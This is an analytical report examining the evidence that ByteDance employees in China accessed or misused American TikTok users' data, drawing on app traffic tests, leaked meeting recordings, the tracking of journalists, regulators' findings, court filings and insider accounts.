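**Censorship.** Lin also searched TikTok for 5,420 keyword combinations that the Chinese app WeChat had censored. Only four of the 4,685 responses captured were empty. Three of those combinations concerned self-harm, and the fourth, an insult paired with part of the Chinese name for the Red Cross, worked normally when Lin tried it again months later. Douyin restricted 158 of the 392 combinations tested there. Lin also tracked 28,051 TikTok posts in spring 2020, of which 279 disappeared and stayed down, including at least 16 that criticized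 China's government or portrayed the country negatively. Most similar posts stayed up, and Lin could not tell whether TikTok or the users had removed the missing ones.

### A disputed connection to China

In July 2022 the security firm Internet 2.0 reported that TikTok's iPhone app had connected to a server in mainland China run by Guizhou BaishanCloud. According to Basic Thinking, the firm tested version 25.1.1 for iPhone and 25.1.3 for Android. TikTok told The Guardian that the server's address was in Singapore and that the traffic did not leave the region.

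The blog Pixel Envy (2022) pointed out that the reported location of the address kept changing and was only sometimes in China. Databases that match internet addresses to places are often wrong, so a shifting result is poor evidence of where a machine is. Internet 2.0 did not find the connection in the Android app.

### Keystrokes in the in-app browser

TikTok opens web links in a browser built into the app. In August 2022 the software developer Felix Krause (2022) published a web page that lists the JavaScript commands an iPhone app adds to any site it displays. He opened it inside TikTok and found that the app's code received a signal each time the user pressed a key or tapped on someone else's website, including when typing in a password or credit card field. Krause wrote that this was technically "the equivalent of installing a keylogger".

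His results for other apps, from the same week, were mixed:

- Instagram's browser monitored taps and noticed when a user selected a text field, but Krause did not report that it monitored keystrokes.
- Facebook and its Messenger app also added code that modified pages.
- Snapchat and Robinhood added nothing that he could detect.
- Twitter and Reddit used Apple's own browser component, which prevents an app from adding code.

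TikTok was also the only app he compared that had its own browser but no button to open the page in the phone's default browser.

TikTok confirmed that the code existed, but a spokesperson said the company used it only for debugging, troubleshooting and performance monitoring, such as checking how quickly a page loads. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *TikTok's In-App Browser Reportedly Capable of Monitoring Anything You Type* (2022), TikTok also denied that it collected "keystroke or text inputs through this code". It is not obvious why measuring loading speed would require a signal for every key press. But Krause had not examined the app's traffic, and later added a note to his article stressing that he did not claim TikTok had logged or sent anything. His finding shows that TikTok could have recorded what people typed, which is the lowest of the four levels of claim.

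Krause also warned that a clean result from his tool proved little. Since 2020, Apple has let apps run JavaScript in an isolated space that a website cannot detect, so a company could hide the same code with a small change.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Internet Safety Labs, which tests apps for privacy risks, examined TikTok's main iPhone and Android apps using one adult and one child profile. LeVasseur, Knapp and Simpson (2026) reported in *TikTok's Real Privacy Risks* that nearly all the traffic went to servers TikTok owned or to obvious contractors such as Akamai. The only outside advertising addresses belonged to Facebook and AppsFlyer, two of the trackers Lin had found. The researchers considered TikTok "very much like Facebook" in what it shared. Judging by the privacy labels that companies fill in for Apple's app store, Facebook collected significantly more personal data than TikTok.

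They saw only one address that Oracle owned, even though TikTok said it kept US data in Oracle's cloud. This is consistent with TikTok's claim, because a server with a TikTok name can run on Oracle's machines. An address is therefore weak evidence of who operates the computer behind it.

Outside tests can show that an app collects more data than its maker discloses. RedNote is a Chinese app that gained many American users when a TikTok ban seemed likely. SRLabs, a security research firm, found that the app collected phones' permanent IMEI numbers and other data without disclosing it.

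Testing the TikTok app alone also misses TikTok's other sources of data. LeVasseur and colleagues report that nearly 48,000 other apps contain TikTok code for functions such as logging in, sharing videos or measuring advertisements.

### What tests on a phone cannot show

Each result applies only to the version of the app tested and to what the researcher did with it. The Journal, for instance, looked only at what TikTok sent from a fresh installation, before anyone had created an account. Tests can also miss features controlled from the server. If ByteDance turned one on only for a few chosen users, a researcher's phone would probably never receive it.

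The larger gap is that these tests do not show what happens to user data on the servers. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, TikTok's chief executive, Chew (2023), cited Citizen Lab's results immediately after saying that TikTok had never shared US user data with the Chinese government. Citizen Lab's director, Deibert (2023), objected the same month in *My statement on TikTok’s continuing references to Citizen Lab research*. He wrote that executives were wrongly presenting the study as "somehow exculpatory", when it had "no visibility into what happened to user data" after the app sent it.

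Deibert was right. When an engineer in Beijing opens a record on a server in Virginia, nothing passes through the user's phone, so a recording of the phone's traffic would not show it. A test that finds nothing suspicious can rule out a crude backdoor in the version tested, but it does not cover ByteDance's internal data tools. Oracle later gained access to TikTok's source code, which outside researchers never had, but source code does not record which employees opened a file.

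## The leaked recordings and the consultants' "backdoor" remark

The most detailed early evidence about ByteDance's internal data tools came from people who worked with them. On 17 June 2022, Emily Baker-White reported in BuzzFeed News that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly accessed non-public data about American users. She based her article on leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings. *Documents for the record* (2023), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's collection of papers from a hearing on TikTok, reproduces the text.

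### What employees said in the meetings

The meetings ranged from small discussions between company leaders and consultants to presentations for all the policy staff. Baker-White also had screenshots and other documents that supported the audio. She did not name the speakers.

By her count, nine employees made 14 statements indicating that engineers in China "had access" to American users' data. The statements cover the period from September 2021 to January 2022, when the recordings end. In a September meeting, a member of the Trust and Safety department said, "Everything is seen in China." That same month, a director described an engineer in Beijing as a "Master Admin" who "has access to everything".

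She also counted nine statements in which eight employees described situations where American staff had to ask colleagues in China how US user data was flowing, because they had neither the permissions nor the knowledge to find out themselves. This may be the more worrying finding. An engineer in Beijing can have a good reason for an approved account, but a company cannot reliably limit access if the people responsible for limiting it don't know which routes to the data exist.

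In four recordings, employees in charge of a tool could not work out what parts of it did. A data scientist said in November 2021 that for many tools "nobody has really documented, uh, like, a how-to", and that some contained items whose purpose nobody knew.

These people were talking at work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate for the public. But they spoke loosely, and someone in Trust and Safety may have known only a few of the company's systems. Baker-White quoted only some of the 14 statements, and "had access" can mean either that engineers were permitted to open the data or that they did open it. Elsewhere in the article she described situations in which staff in China "accessed" the data, so at least some of them did open it. She published no access logs, so it is unclear how often they did this or whose records they opened.

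### The October 2021 testimony

TikTok first testified to Congress during the months the recordings cover, when Michael Beckerman, its head of public policy for the Americas, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 26 October 2021. The official transcript is in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Kids Online* (2024).

Senator Blackburn asked whether any ByteDance employees had access to TikTok user data. Beckerman replied that TikTok stored US data in the United States, with backups in Singapore, and had a "world renowned U.S. based security team that handles access to the data". She then asked whether the company's engineers had access to algorithms and data. He began to say that TikTok had engineers in the United States and elsewhere, but she interrupted, saying "That answer is yes."

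TikTok's privacy policy allowed it to share everything it collected with its "corporate group", and Senator Ted Cruz asked whether that group included ByteDance. Beckerman eventually said it did, and added that any sharing was "Under U.S. access control".

Baker-White contrasted the recordings with this testimony, though she paraphrased Beckerman as saying that the security team "decides" who gets access, when he had used the vaguer word "handles". Neither version strictly contradicts the recordings, because an American team could have approved every account in China. But Beckerman did not tell Blackburn that the answer to her question was yes.

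In written answers to senators after the hearing, TikTok said that some ByteDance companies provided technical support and accessed US user data remotely when the work required it. The company limited this access by restricting who could open each dataset, logging the access and setting time limits. It told Cruz that ByteDance employees in China did not have "unrestricted access".

The "Master Admin" remark is hard to reconcile with that last answer. If the director was right that the engineer could open everything, TikTok had not restricted that engineer to particular datasets. Large computer systems do need administrators with wide permissions, though, and TikTok may have logged everything this one did.

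The eight employees' accounts of asking China for help also cast doubt on the claim that Americans controlled access. But these employees may not have been on the security team, which may have known more. The recordings therefore make the testimony look incomplete but do not prove that Beckerman lied. Baker-White wrote that the company "may have misled" lawmakers by playing down access from China.

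TikTok was still defending the testimony a year later. In June 2023, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote that new press reports "directly contradict" the company's statements, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Probe TikTok Over Storing Sensitive Data In China*, from Blackburn's office. TikTok replied that its executives had been talking about "protected" data, the category that Project Texas would confine to the United States.

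The dates weaken this defence. In a September 2021 recording, a consultant said that lawyers were still working out what would count as protected. In January 2022 a TikTok manager announced that unique IDs, which identify an account or a device, would not be protected. Beckerman testified between those two meetings and spoke of "U.S. user data" without qualification.

### Who the "external auditor" was

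BuzzFeed's subheading attributed the "backdoor" remark to "an external auditor". In the article, the speaker is a consultant on a team from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American firm that does much of its work for the US government. One of the consultants told TikTok employees that the team had arrived in February 2021 to help manage the Project Texas data migration. Fourteen of the recordings include conversations with or about this team.

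The consultants traced how data moved through internal tools for making charts, moderating content and earning revenue. In September 2021, one of them told colleagues that there was "some backdoor to access user data in almost all of them", and called this "exhausting".

A TikTok director said that the consultants reported to the company's own chief of US data defence, which would mean they were not auditors in the usual sense of people who check a company on behalf of outsiders and publish a formal opinion. The speaker was therefore close to the systems and had no evident wish to embarrass the client, which makes the remark more credible. But it was a comment in a meeting, with no published report that anyone could check.

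Booz Allen's spokesperson, Jessica Klenk, called Baker-White's account "inaccurate" but would not say what was wrong with it or confirm that TikTok was a client. Two weeks later TikTok named Booz Allen as a source of expert help on Project Texas, so Klenk was probably objecting to some other detail.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce also reprinted an October 2022 Forbes article about a dispute over Booz Allen's role. ByteDance's internal audit department had investigated Roland Cloutier, then TikTok's security chief, over claims that he pushed contracts worth millions of dollars to friends at American security vendors. One inquiry focused on his organisation's relationship with the firm. Forbes saw nothing that settled the allegations, and some employees considered them a pretext for forcing Cloutier out. Even if the allegations were true, the consultants could still have been right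 about the tools.

### How an internal tool can expose protected data

Baker-White did not describe in detail how the tools worked, but an invented example shows the general problem. Suppose TikTok's main database contains Americans' phone numbers and rejects any request from an employee's account in Beijing. The company also has a moderation tool that shows reviewers a user's record beside a reported video. To fetch these records, the tool uses its own account, which has permission to read the whole database.

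1. An engineer in Beijing logs in to the tool and enters an American's username.
2. The tool sends a request to the database from its own account.
3. The database software checks the tool's permissions, which are valid, and never checks the engineer's.
4. The full record comes back, including the phone number, and the tool displays it.

The engineer has now read a number that he could not have retrieved directly from the database. The database log may record only a request from the moderation tool, in which case an investigator who searched it for employees in China would find nothing. The tool may have its own log of who used it, but the investigator would have to know to look there.

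Copies of user data cause a second problem. A charting tool might copy records into its own storage every night so that analysts can draw graphs without slowing down the app. If TikTok later tightened permissions on the main database, anyone with an account on the charting tool could still open the copies.

To close these routes, engineers have to find every tool, learn what data it fetches, and either remove the data or make the tool check the permissions of the person using it. This is slow when nobody has documented the tools, which would explain why the consultant found it exhausting.

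The people who maintain a tool could also reopen a route to the data later. A TikTok policy employee said in September 2021 that product and engineering staff might still find a way in because "it's their tools" and "They built them all in China". Moving the data to Oracle would not necessarily prevent this. In January 2022 TikTok's head of global cyber and data defence said that Oracle was "just giving us bare metal", meaning physical machines on which TikTok would run its own software.

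Supervision of the work was also in doubt. TikTok was hiring a separate US engineering team to control access to sensitive data, and one member said that Chinese nationals could not join it. But BuzzFeed had reported in March 2022 that the team answered to ByteDance's leadership in China.

### Which kind of backdoor

The consultant's remark fits the loose meaning of "backdoor" better than the strict one, which requires something hidden. Employees used these tools openly for ordinary work, and TikTok was paying the consultants to look for such routes.

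Some readers, including Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still took the remark in the strict sense. In March 2023 she cited it as a sign that TikTok "appears to have deliberately engineered access" for certain people. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce included her paper in the same record. The consultant had not said why the routes existed, and convenience or carelessness would explain them as well as a plan would.

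Frederick also wrote that the audio confirmed engineers in China had accessed birthdays and phone numbers. Baker-White had named these as examples of the sensitive information Project Texas was supposed to protect, but she did not report which details the engineers had accessed.

The consultant's team had been working for about seven months by then, so the remark was informed, but it was still an impression, introduced with "I feel like". The consultant did not mention China in that sentence, distinguish private data from public posts, or claim that anyone had used the routes improperly.

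Access routes found in almost every tool are more likely to come from engineers building the tools quickly without separating American data from the rest. A spy would have little reason to put a secret way into so many tools, where consultants were likely to notice it. A hidden backdoor remains possible, because a data scientist who did not know what a function was for might not be able to tell whether it was secret or just forgotten.

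### TikTok's replies

Hours before the article appeared, TikTok announced that it had changed where it stored US data by default, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why A Bunch Of Lawmakers Are Asking Questions About TikTok*. TikTok's post, *Delivering on our US data governance* (Calamug, 2022), said that all US user traffic now went to Oracle's cloud. The Washington Times (2022) reported that TikTok and Oracle would also create data management protocols for Oracle to audit.

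This was a real change, but it mainly concerned storage, and TikTok still kept backups in its own data centres in Virginia and Singapore. The company later said it took until January 2023 to store all new protected data exclusively in the new system, where, with limited exceptions, only staff of its US data subsidiary could open it. TikTok began deleting the older copies that March and had not finished by June 2023. The announcement therefore did not mean that access from China had ended.

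BuzzFeed's Baker-White sent TikTok a long list of examples and questions. A spokesperson, Maureen Shanahan, answered with a short statement about hiring experts and wanting to "remove any doubt" about security. She did not dispute any particular recording.

Nine Republican senators, led by Blackburn, wrote to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, on 27 June. In his reply of 30 June (TikTok, 2022), Chew complained of "allegations and insinuations that are incorrect", but acknowledged that employees in China could have access to data, with the approval they needed depending on how sensitive it was.

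The senators had also asked which employees had access, when and for what purposes. Chew described the approval system but gave no names, numbers or dates. He wrote that he stood by Beckerman's testimony.

Chew argued that the people on the recordings often did not see "the full picture". An employee might be doing one step of a larger project, or running a test, without realising it. This could explain an exaggeration such as "Everything is seen in China". It explains less well why nine employees made similar statements over five months, although they may all have been repeating the same belief.

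Chew's main argument was that the recordings showed TikTok fixing the problem. He wrote that BuzzFeed had got one thing right, that the meetings "were in service of Project Texas's aim to halt this data access". But Baker-White had written this about "the vast majority of situations" in which staff in China accessed US data, not the meetings. Chew's version omits her statement that the access took place and her qualification that the explanation did not cover every case.

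Even so, Chew's argument has some merit. To close a route, an American employee might have to ask a tool's builder, an engineer in Beijing, to open some records and show where they came from. That would count as access from China, even though its purpose was to end such access. But if TikTok was still looking for these routes between September 2021 and January 2022, they were open when Beckerman testified in October 2021.

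On 14 September 2022 V Pappas, TikTok's chief operating officer, disputed BuzzFeed's report under oath at another Senate hearing. According to Tubefilter (2022), Pappas acknowledged that TikTok had employees in China but insisted that it did not share US user data with the Chinese government. Baker-White had not claimed that it did; she had written that ByteDance employees accessed the data, which Tubefilter misreported as access by "officials in China".

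### The recordings and the four levels of claim

The recordings leave little doubt that access from China was possible. TikTok had already told a court this in 2020, and it confirmed it in its 2022 letter. The recordings are also good evidence that employees in China actually opened American users' data. Several people described this without being prompted by a reporter, and TikTok did not deny it when Baker-White or the senators asked. Only access logs could show how much data those employees opened.

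The published quotations contain no example of misuse. Baker-White linked most of the data access to the effort to end it, which suggests that most of it was not misuse. ByteDance later admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists, but that evidence came from a separate investigation.

Nothing Baker-White quoted shows the Chinese state requesting or receiving the data. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told her the worry was that Chinese intelligence could obtain the data as long as people in China could open it, but he did not say this had happened. The closest the recordings come to showing direction by the Chinese state is a data scientist's remark in January 2022, "I get my instructions from the main office in Beijing." That office was ByteDance's, and a subsidiary's staff often take instructions from the parent company.

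Politicians nevertheless treated the recordings as proof of spying. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, the nine senators wrote that TikTok and ByteDance were using their access "to surveil Americans". After Chew replied, Blackburn said that if Americans were on TikTok, "Communist China has their information", in her office's *Blackburn Blasts China's TikTok for Sharing Americans' Data* (2022). Chew had denied this in his letter. The recordings cannot settle that dispute, because an engineer who handed over a copy of the data in Beijing would have had no reason to mention it in a meeting with American colleagues.

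## Former employees' accounts, admitted misuse and regulators' findings

Six months after BuzzFeed News reported on the leaked recordings, ByteDance admitted that some of its employees had used TikTok data to try to identify people who were talking to the press. Its general counsel, Erich Andersen, told staff in an email on 22 December 2022, and the company confirmed the main facts to reporters. This admission is harder to dispute than any other evidence that TikTok data was misused, because ByteDance had a strong incentive to deny it.

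### The tracking of journalists

In the summer of 2022, ByteDance's internal audit team tried to find out who had leaked company information. The Japan Times (2022) reported that team members looked up the IP addresses of a former BuzzFeed reporter and a Financial Times reporter to see whether either had been in the same place as employees they suspected, but did not find the leakers.

An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and a company can record it whenever an app contacts the company's servers. Phones on the same Wi-Fi network usually share one public address. If a reporter meets a ByteDance engineer in a café and both their phones connect to TikTok over the café's Wi-Fi, the company's records will show both accounts at the same address in the same hour. An auditor who compares the two accounts' records can infer that they met.

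The method is unreliable. Mobile carriers often share an IP address among many customers, so two strangers can appear to be together. Two people at the same table can also have different addresses if only one is using the Wi-Fi. ByteDance did not say why its search failed.

Forbes reported in October 2022 that a ByteDance team planned to use TikTok to monitor the locations of particular Americans. TikTok answered that it could not monitor them this way because it did not collect precise GPS data from US users, and that nobody had ever used the app to target journalists. The company then had an outside law firm investigate. The firm uncovered the improper access, according to *TikTok’s latest data privacy blunder will ‘significantly’ undermine public trust* (Wagner, 2022). TikTok's statement about GPS may have been accurate, but the improper access did not require GPS, and the statement about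 journalists was wrong.

ByteDance acknowledged looking at the data of two journalists and some people connected to them. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) counted at least four journalists: Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times and three former BuzzFeed reporters, Emily Baker-White, Katharine Schwab and Richard Nieva. Baker-White had written the article about the recordings.

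Four employees lost their jobs, two in the United States and two in China. CNN's *TikTok confirms that journalists’ data was accessed by employees* reported that ByteDance fired all four, but Wagner, citing The New York Times, wrote that one had resigned. ByteDance also restructured the audit team.

The company blamed individuals. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff that those involved had "misused their authority", and ByteDance's chief executive, Rubo Liang, wrote of "the misconduct of a few individuals". But the auditors were working on an investigation that the company had opened. In a statement to BuzzFeed News, a ByteDance spokesperson referred to people who had "directly participated in or overseen the misguided plan", which implies that the auditors had a plan and at least one supervisor. In a paper reprinted by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Kara Frederick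 of the Heritage Foundation wrote that the effort was known internally as Project Raven and that employees in China had approved it.

Chew's word "authority" also suggests why TikTok's controls did not prevent the tracking. Permission checks can verify who is requesting a record, but usually not the reason for the request. An auditor with a valid account can therefore look up a reporter's data as easily as the data of an employee suspected of fraud. At the end of June 2022, Chew had assured senators that a US-based team oversaw approvals for access from China. The tracking happened that summer, and two of the four people involved were in the United States, so keeping the data away from China would not have been enough to stop it.

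In *Information Looking for People*, a review of Baker-White's book on TikTok, Barrett (2026) wrote that ByteDance had done precisely what its representatives had sworn to Congress it would not and could not do. TikTok had created TTUSDS, the subsidiary meant to guard US data, in May 2022. David Newman, a senior official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argued in a sworn declaration of July 2024, included in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, that the tracking later in 2022 showed ByteDance's own staff still had "significant levels of access". He added that, as he understood it, audits of TTUSDS still took place in China in 2024.

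Newman acknowledged that ByteDance had no obligation to the government yet to keep TTUSDS independent, because the two sides had not signed an agreement. TikTok was also still building the separate system for US data. The tracking is therefore strong evidence that the old controls failed, but weaker evidence about the new ones.

Of the four claims, the episode establishes the third, that access was misused, but not the fourth. ByteDance's motive was to protect its own secrets, and nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state ordered the search or received the results. Any company that records IP addresses could do the same to its critics. Still, the auditors picked out particular people and used TikTok's records to try to learn whom they had met, which is something a Chinese security officer might want done.

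The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in late 2022. ABC30 reported in March 2023 that the department's Criminal Division was leading it with the FBI and federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of Virginia. According to KTSA's *DOJ investigating TikTok parent company for possible spying on U.S. citizens*, the department declined to comment, while ByteDance repeated that it condemned what the employees had done. The Commonwealth Club's advertisement for a talk about Baker-White's 2025 book still described the investigation as "ongoing", and prosecutors had not announced any charges by then.

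### The Irish decision on European users' data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok for the European Union because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In September 2021 it opened an inquiry that directly examined access from China to user data. It announced its decision, which included fines totalling €530 million, on 2 May 2025.

The case depended on the difference between storing data in a country and reading it from there. TikTok told the Commission that it kept Europeans' data in the United States and Singapore, and that staff in China could open some of it remotely. EU law treats such remote access as a transfer to China, which is allowed only if the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to what it has in the EU.

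The European Commission has decided that a few countries' laws protect personal data well enough. China is not one of those countries, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, which are data protection promises that the sender and the recipient sign. Because these clauses do not bind the Chinese state, the sender must also assess whether Chinese law would let the authorities override the promises and, if so, add safeguards that prevent it.

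TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence as materially different from EU standards, but the Irish regulators found that the company had not adequately addressed the possibility that Chinese authorities would use them to reach Europeans' data. This failure accounted for €485 million of the €530 million fine. The other €45 million was for failing to tell users, before a new privacy policy in December 2022, that staff in China could access their data.

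Because TikTok had to demonstrate that the data was safe, the regulators did not need to show that anyone in the Chinese government had seen it, and they did not claim that anyone had. The decision is still the most authoritative confirmation of the second claim, that employees in China had access, but it concerns European users, not American ones.

TikTok told the Irish regulators throughout the inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told them it had found a limited amount of such data there in February. TikTok said it had since deleted the data. The regulators opened a second inquiry in July 2025 to examine this storage.

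The mistake may have been honest. TikTok reported it voluntarily, and American employees on the leaked recordings had also struggled to find out where data went. But even an honest mistake is worrying, because TikTok had given the same kind of assurance about storage in the United States. If the company could be wrong for years while answering a regulator's questions, its unaudited statements deserve less weight.

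TikTok said it would appeal against the whole decision. It argued that the regulators had focused on a period ending in May 2023 and given too little weight to Project Clover, its €12 billion programme to protect European data, which resembles Project Texas. It also said that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never given them any.

### What the 2026 settlement left out

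On 21 August 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced that TikTok and ByteDance would pay $400 million to settle a lawsuit in which the government accused them of collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The settlement contained no finding of liability, and Claims Journal (2026) noted that it needed a court's approval.

The lawsuit began with an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In June 2024 the FTC referred two allegations to the Justice Department, which represents it in such cases. One concerned children, and the other was that TikTok had deceived Americans by not telling them that ByteDance employees in Beijing would have access to their personal and financial information. TIME reported that month, citing people familiar with the decision, that the department would drop the second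 allegation. The settlement therefore left the issue out only because the department had removed it two years earlier, under President Biden.

A former FTC official later told the New York Post that investigators had found Americans' Social Security and bank account numbers on an internal messaging system that employees in China could use, according to Raw Story's summary of the interview, *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026). "We knew that China-based employees accessed information" on it, the official said. If this is right, the FTC had evidence that staff in China opened the system's contents, not just that they had permission to. But the official was anonymous, and the FTC has not published the evidence.

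The Justice Department never publicly explained why it dropped the allegation. It may have thought the claim hard to prove, since TikTok's privacy policy told users that it might share their data with its parent company. It may also have wanted to avoid a conflict with another case. TIME noted that the department can shape a lawsuit to protect national security interests, and at the time its lawyers were defending the divestiture law. A month later they filed Newman's declaration, which contained a very similar account of the messaging system. Dropping the allegation is therefore poor evidence that the department disbelieved it.

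Critics objected more to the settlement's plan to end a 2019 consent order, which had settled an earlier children's privacy case against Musical.ly and required the company to report to the FTC every year on its data collection. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million at once and another $100 million when a court cancelled the order. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's online safety group, complained that the settlement put TikTok "under no new obligations" and ended the old ones.

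A senior Justice Department official replied that TikTok had changed its owners and data practices, and was "not the same company" that the government had sued. That is a reason to stop monitoring the new business, but it does not change what employees in China did under the old one. ByteDance was a party to the settlement and still owns part of the joint venture. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the settlement.

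### Lark and its search tools

The messaging system the former official described was probably Lark, which ByteDance also calls Feishu. Newman gave the government's fullest public description of it in paragraph 119 of his declaration (Joint Appendix, pages 709 and 710).

He wrote that ByteDance and TikTok employees communicated mainly through Lark, and that it had operated on servers in China. While dealing with everyday problems, TikTok staff had at various times posted "significant amounts of restricted U.S. user data" in its chats, including details that could identify people. Lark stored those messages in China, where ByteDance employees could access them. In about 2022, TikTok started an internal project to find and remove this data.

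This would undo much of the benefit of keeping the main database in Virginia. An employee with permission to open a record could paste it into a chat, and no control on the database would prevent that.

Newman also described search tools within Lark. As of 2022, he wrote, engineers in China had built and were running several of them to gather TikTok user data, including Americans'. He gave details of two:

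- One let employees in the United States and China collect information on users in bulk according to what they had posted or expressed, including their views on gun control, abortion and religion.
- The other could collect information in bulk and also trigger the suppression of content when a user used certain words. Some of its rules applied only to users in China. Others "may have been used" on people elsewhere, and TikTok was investigating in about 2022 whether anyone had ever applied them in the United States.

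An employee might use the first tool to list every account that had posted in favour of gun control. Social media companies have ordinary reasons for such searches, including checking how moderators treat a topic, but a list of Americans sorted by religion or politics would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Newman did not say that anyone had made such a list or passed one to the Chinese state. Fortune (2024) reported that the department had accused TikTok of "harnessing the capability" to gather this information, which could give the impression that TikTok had used that capability.

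The rules for users in China are puzzling because ByteDance does not offer TikTok on the mainland. Perhaps the second tool also served Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese app. If so, those rules would be evidence of how ByteDance censored Douyin, but would not by themselves show that it suppressed Americans' posts.

Newman had no first-hand knowledge of any of this. He wrote that he had "reviewed reports of voluntary interviews" with people who knew TikTok's operations and was giving the substance of what they said. He did not name them or say how many there were. TikTok's lawyers could not cross-examine them, and it is unclear whether each point came from several people or only one. But the reports came from law enforcement, and knowingly lying to federal investigators is a crime even in a voluntary interview.

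TikTok responded to the filing by saying that the government had never offered proof of its claims and was relying on secret information. Its objection to secrecy applies to much of Newman's declaration, which has long redacted passages, but not to paragraph 119, which the department published in full. TikTok has a stronger case on the lack of proof, since the department did not release the interview reports, any of the chats, or a picture of either tool.

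Other evidence supports the account of the chats. In May 2023, The New York Times reported that it had seen internal documents showing that TikTok employees had shared American users' driver's licences on Lark, sometimes in groups with thousands of members. Current and former employees told the newspaper that TikTok's Lark data was on servers in China as of late 2022. TikTok said the documents were out of date and did not reflect how it handled protected US data under Project Texas. It did not say they were fake. The next month, it told senators that work in tools like Lark sometimes required user data.

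The former FTC official's account also agrees with Newman's, although the two agencies may have spoken to some of the same people. It is well established that employees put Americans' data into Lark and that colleagues in China could access it. The evidence for the two search tools is much weaker, because it comes almost entirely from the interviews.

### Patrick Ryan's account

Unlike most of the insiders, Patrick Spaulding Ryan gave his name. He led TikTok's security compliance work from March 2020 to June 2022. He told Sternlicht (2024), in *TikTok’s effort to wall off U.S. user data*, that the company had focused on the "front door", its main stores of user data, while "the way to access the network is through employees".

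His account helps explain why separating the data was so difficult. The US data security team had its own version of Lark, which ran in an Oracle data centre in the United States. Colleagues elsewhere in TikTok could not log in to it, so to work with them the team used the general version, which ByteDance controlled from China. According to Ryan, employees routinely shared user data on internal systems of this kind for testing, product development and fixing faults.

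A second former employee, who left in early 2023 and feared losing company shares by speaking openly, confirmed much of this. "That server is in China; it's run by the Chinese," this person said of the general version of Lark.

Ryan was more cautious about other software. He said that ByteDance workers with the right clearance might be able to see what Americans did in the project-management programs Jira and Asana, because the internal network was largely based in China. He could not point to a case of US user data appearing in either program. This caution makes his claim that sharing was routine on Lark more credible.

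A TikTok spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" and blamed "anonymous sources with a preconceived agenda", although Ryan was named. The company said that Lark had servers in several regions, including the United States, but would not say whether TikTok's own staff used those servers. Ryan had already distinguished the version used by staff from the one ByteDance sold to other companies, which he said ran mainly outside China.

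TikTok also gave differing accounts of when it separated US user data. In May 2023 it told The New York Times that it was still moving the data. More than a year later, by Sternlicht's account, its policy team posted that the secure environment had been complete since January 2023. Asked about the difference, a spokesperson said that the environment was ready in January 2023 but that isolating the data inside it was still under way, with no completion date. These statements are compatible if TikTok finished the new system first and moved the data afterwards. They also mean that TikTok had not finished the promised separation when Congress passed the divestiture law in April 2024.

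Ryan left before most of this work, so his account is better evidence about the system in 2022 than about what replaced it. He did not claim that Chinese officials had obtained any data, and Sternlicht wrote that there was no evidence that they had.

### Creators' tax records

Forbes reported in May 2023 that TikTok had used servers in China to store tax information, including Social Security numbers, about some of the Americans and Europeans who earned money from their videos. These earners faced a more immediate risk than ordinary viewers, whose viewing histories may reveal their interests, because a Social Security number with a name and address is enough to attempt identity theft.

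When senators asked about the report, TikTok did not deny it and said only that such records were not the user data its testimony had referred to. That reply does not rebut the central allegation, and the former FTC official's remark about Social Security numbers gives the allegation some further support. Storage in China also simplifies the legal argument, because TikTok could not object that Chinese law does not reach data held abroad.

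In April 2024 Forbes reported that ByteDance workers in China could also open American advertisers' data, including tax information, as Sternlicht noted. Neither report contained evidence that anyone had used the records for fraud or given them to the Chinese government.

### The 2023 whistleblower

In March 2023 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, about a former ByteDance employee who had contacted him. According to Frederick's summary of the letter, the employee said colleagues could "switch between Chinese and U.S. data" with one click in a company tool, "just like a light switch".

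The comparison implies that the controls were weak, but the ability to switch between datasets is not necessarily improper. A charting program might let an analyst choose a country from a menu and see only totals, such as the number of videos watched per day, which would reveal nothing about any individual. A program that displayed individual accounts would let anyone with a login browse Americans' records. The phrases Frederick quoted do not show which kind of program the employee meant.

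The same month, The Washington Post published an interview with a former TikTok employee who had met congressional staff. The employee, who may or may not have been Hawley's source, argued that Project Texas would not keep Americans' data from ByteDance and that TikTok would have to rebuild much of its software. TikTok called the allegations unfounded and said the employee had left well before the company finalized the plan.

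That objection is reasonable for a prediction about Project Texas, but not for a description of the earlier system. The whistleblower's claim of easy access under that system agrees with the consultant's "backdoor" remark on the recordings, though nobody has published independent confirmation of the one-click switch.

### Yintao Yu's claim of party access

Only one well-known insider alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had direct access. Yintao Yu, a former head of engineering for ByteDance in the United States, sued the company in California in May 2023 for wrongful dismissal. He alleged that a party committee in ByteDance's Beijing office had "supreme access" to all company data, including data stored in the United States. In a later filing, he alleged that committee members had used a special login, which he called a "god credential", to monitor protesters and activists in Hong Kong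 in 2018.

If true, this would directly support the fourth claim. A committee with its own login would not need to send ByteDance a formal request, so TikTok's repeated statement that Beijing had never asked for data could be accurate without ruling out that the committee had access to it.

ByteDance called the allegations baseless. It said Yu had worked there for less than a year, until July 2018, on Flipagram, an app it had since discontinued. Yu said he had stayed until November 2018. By either account he left within a few months of TikTok's US relaunch in August 2018, so he was poorly placed to know who could open American TikTok users' records in later years. He was also seeking money from the company, and he made the allegations public almost five years after leaving.

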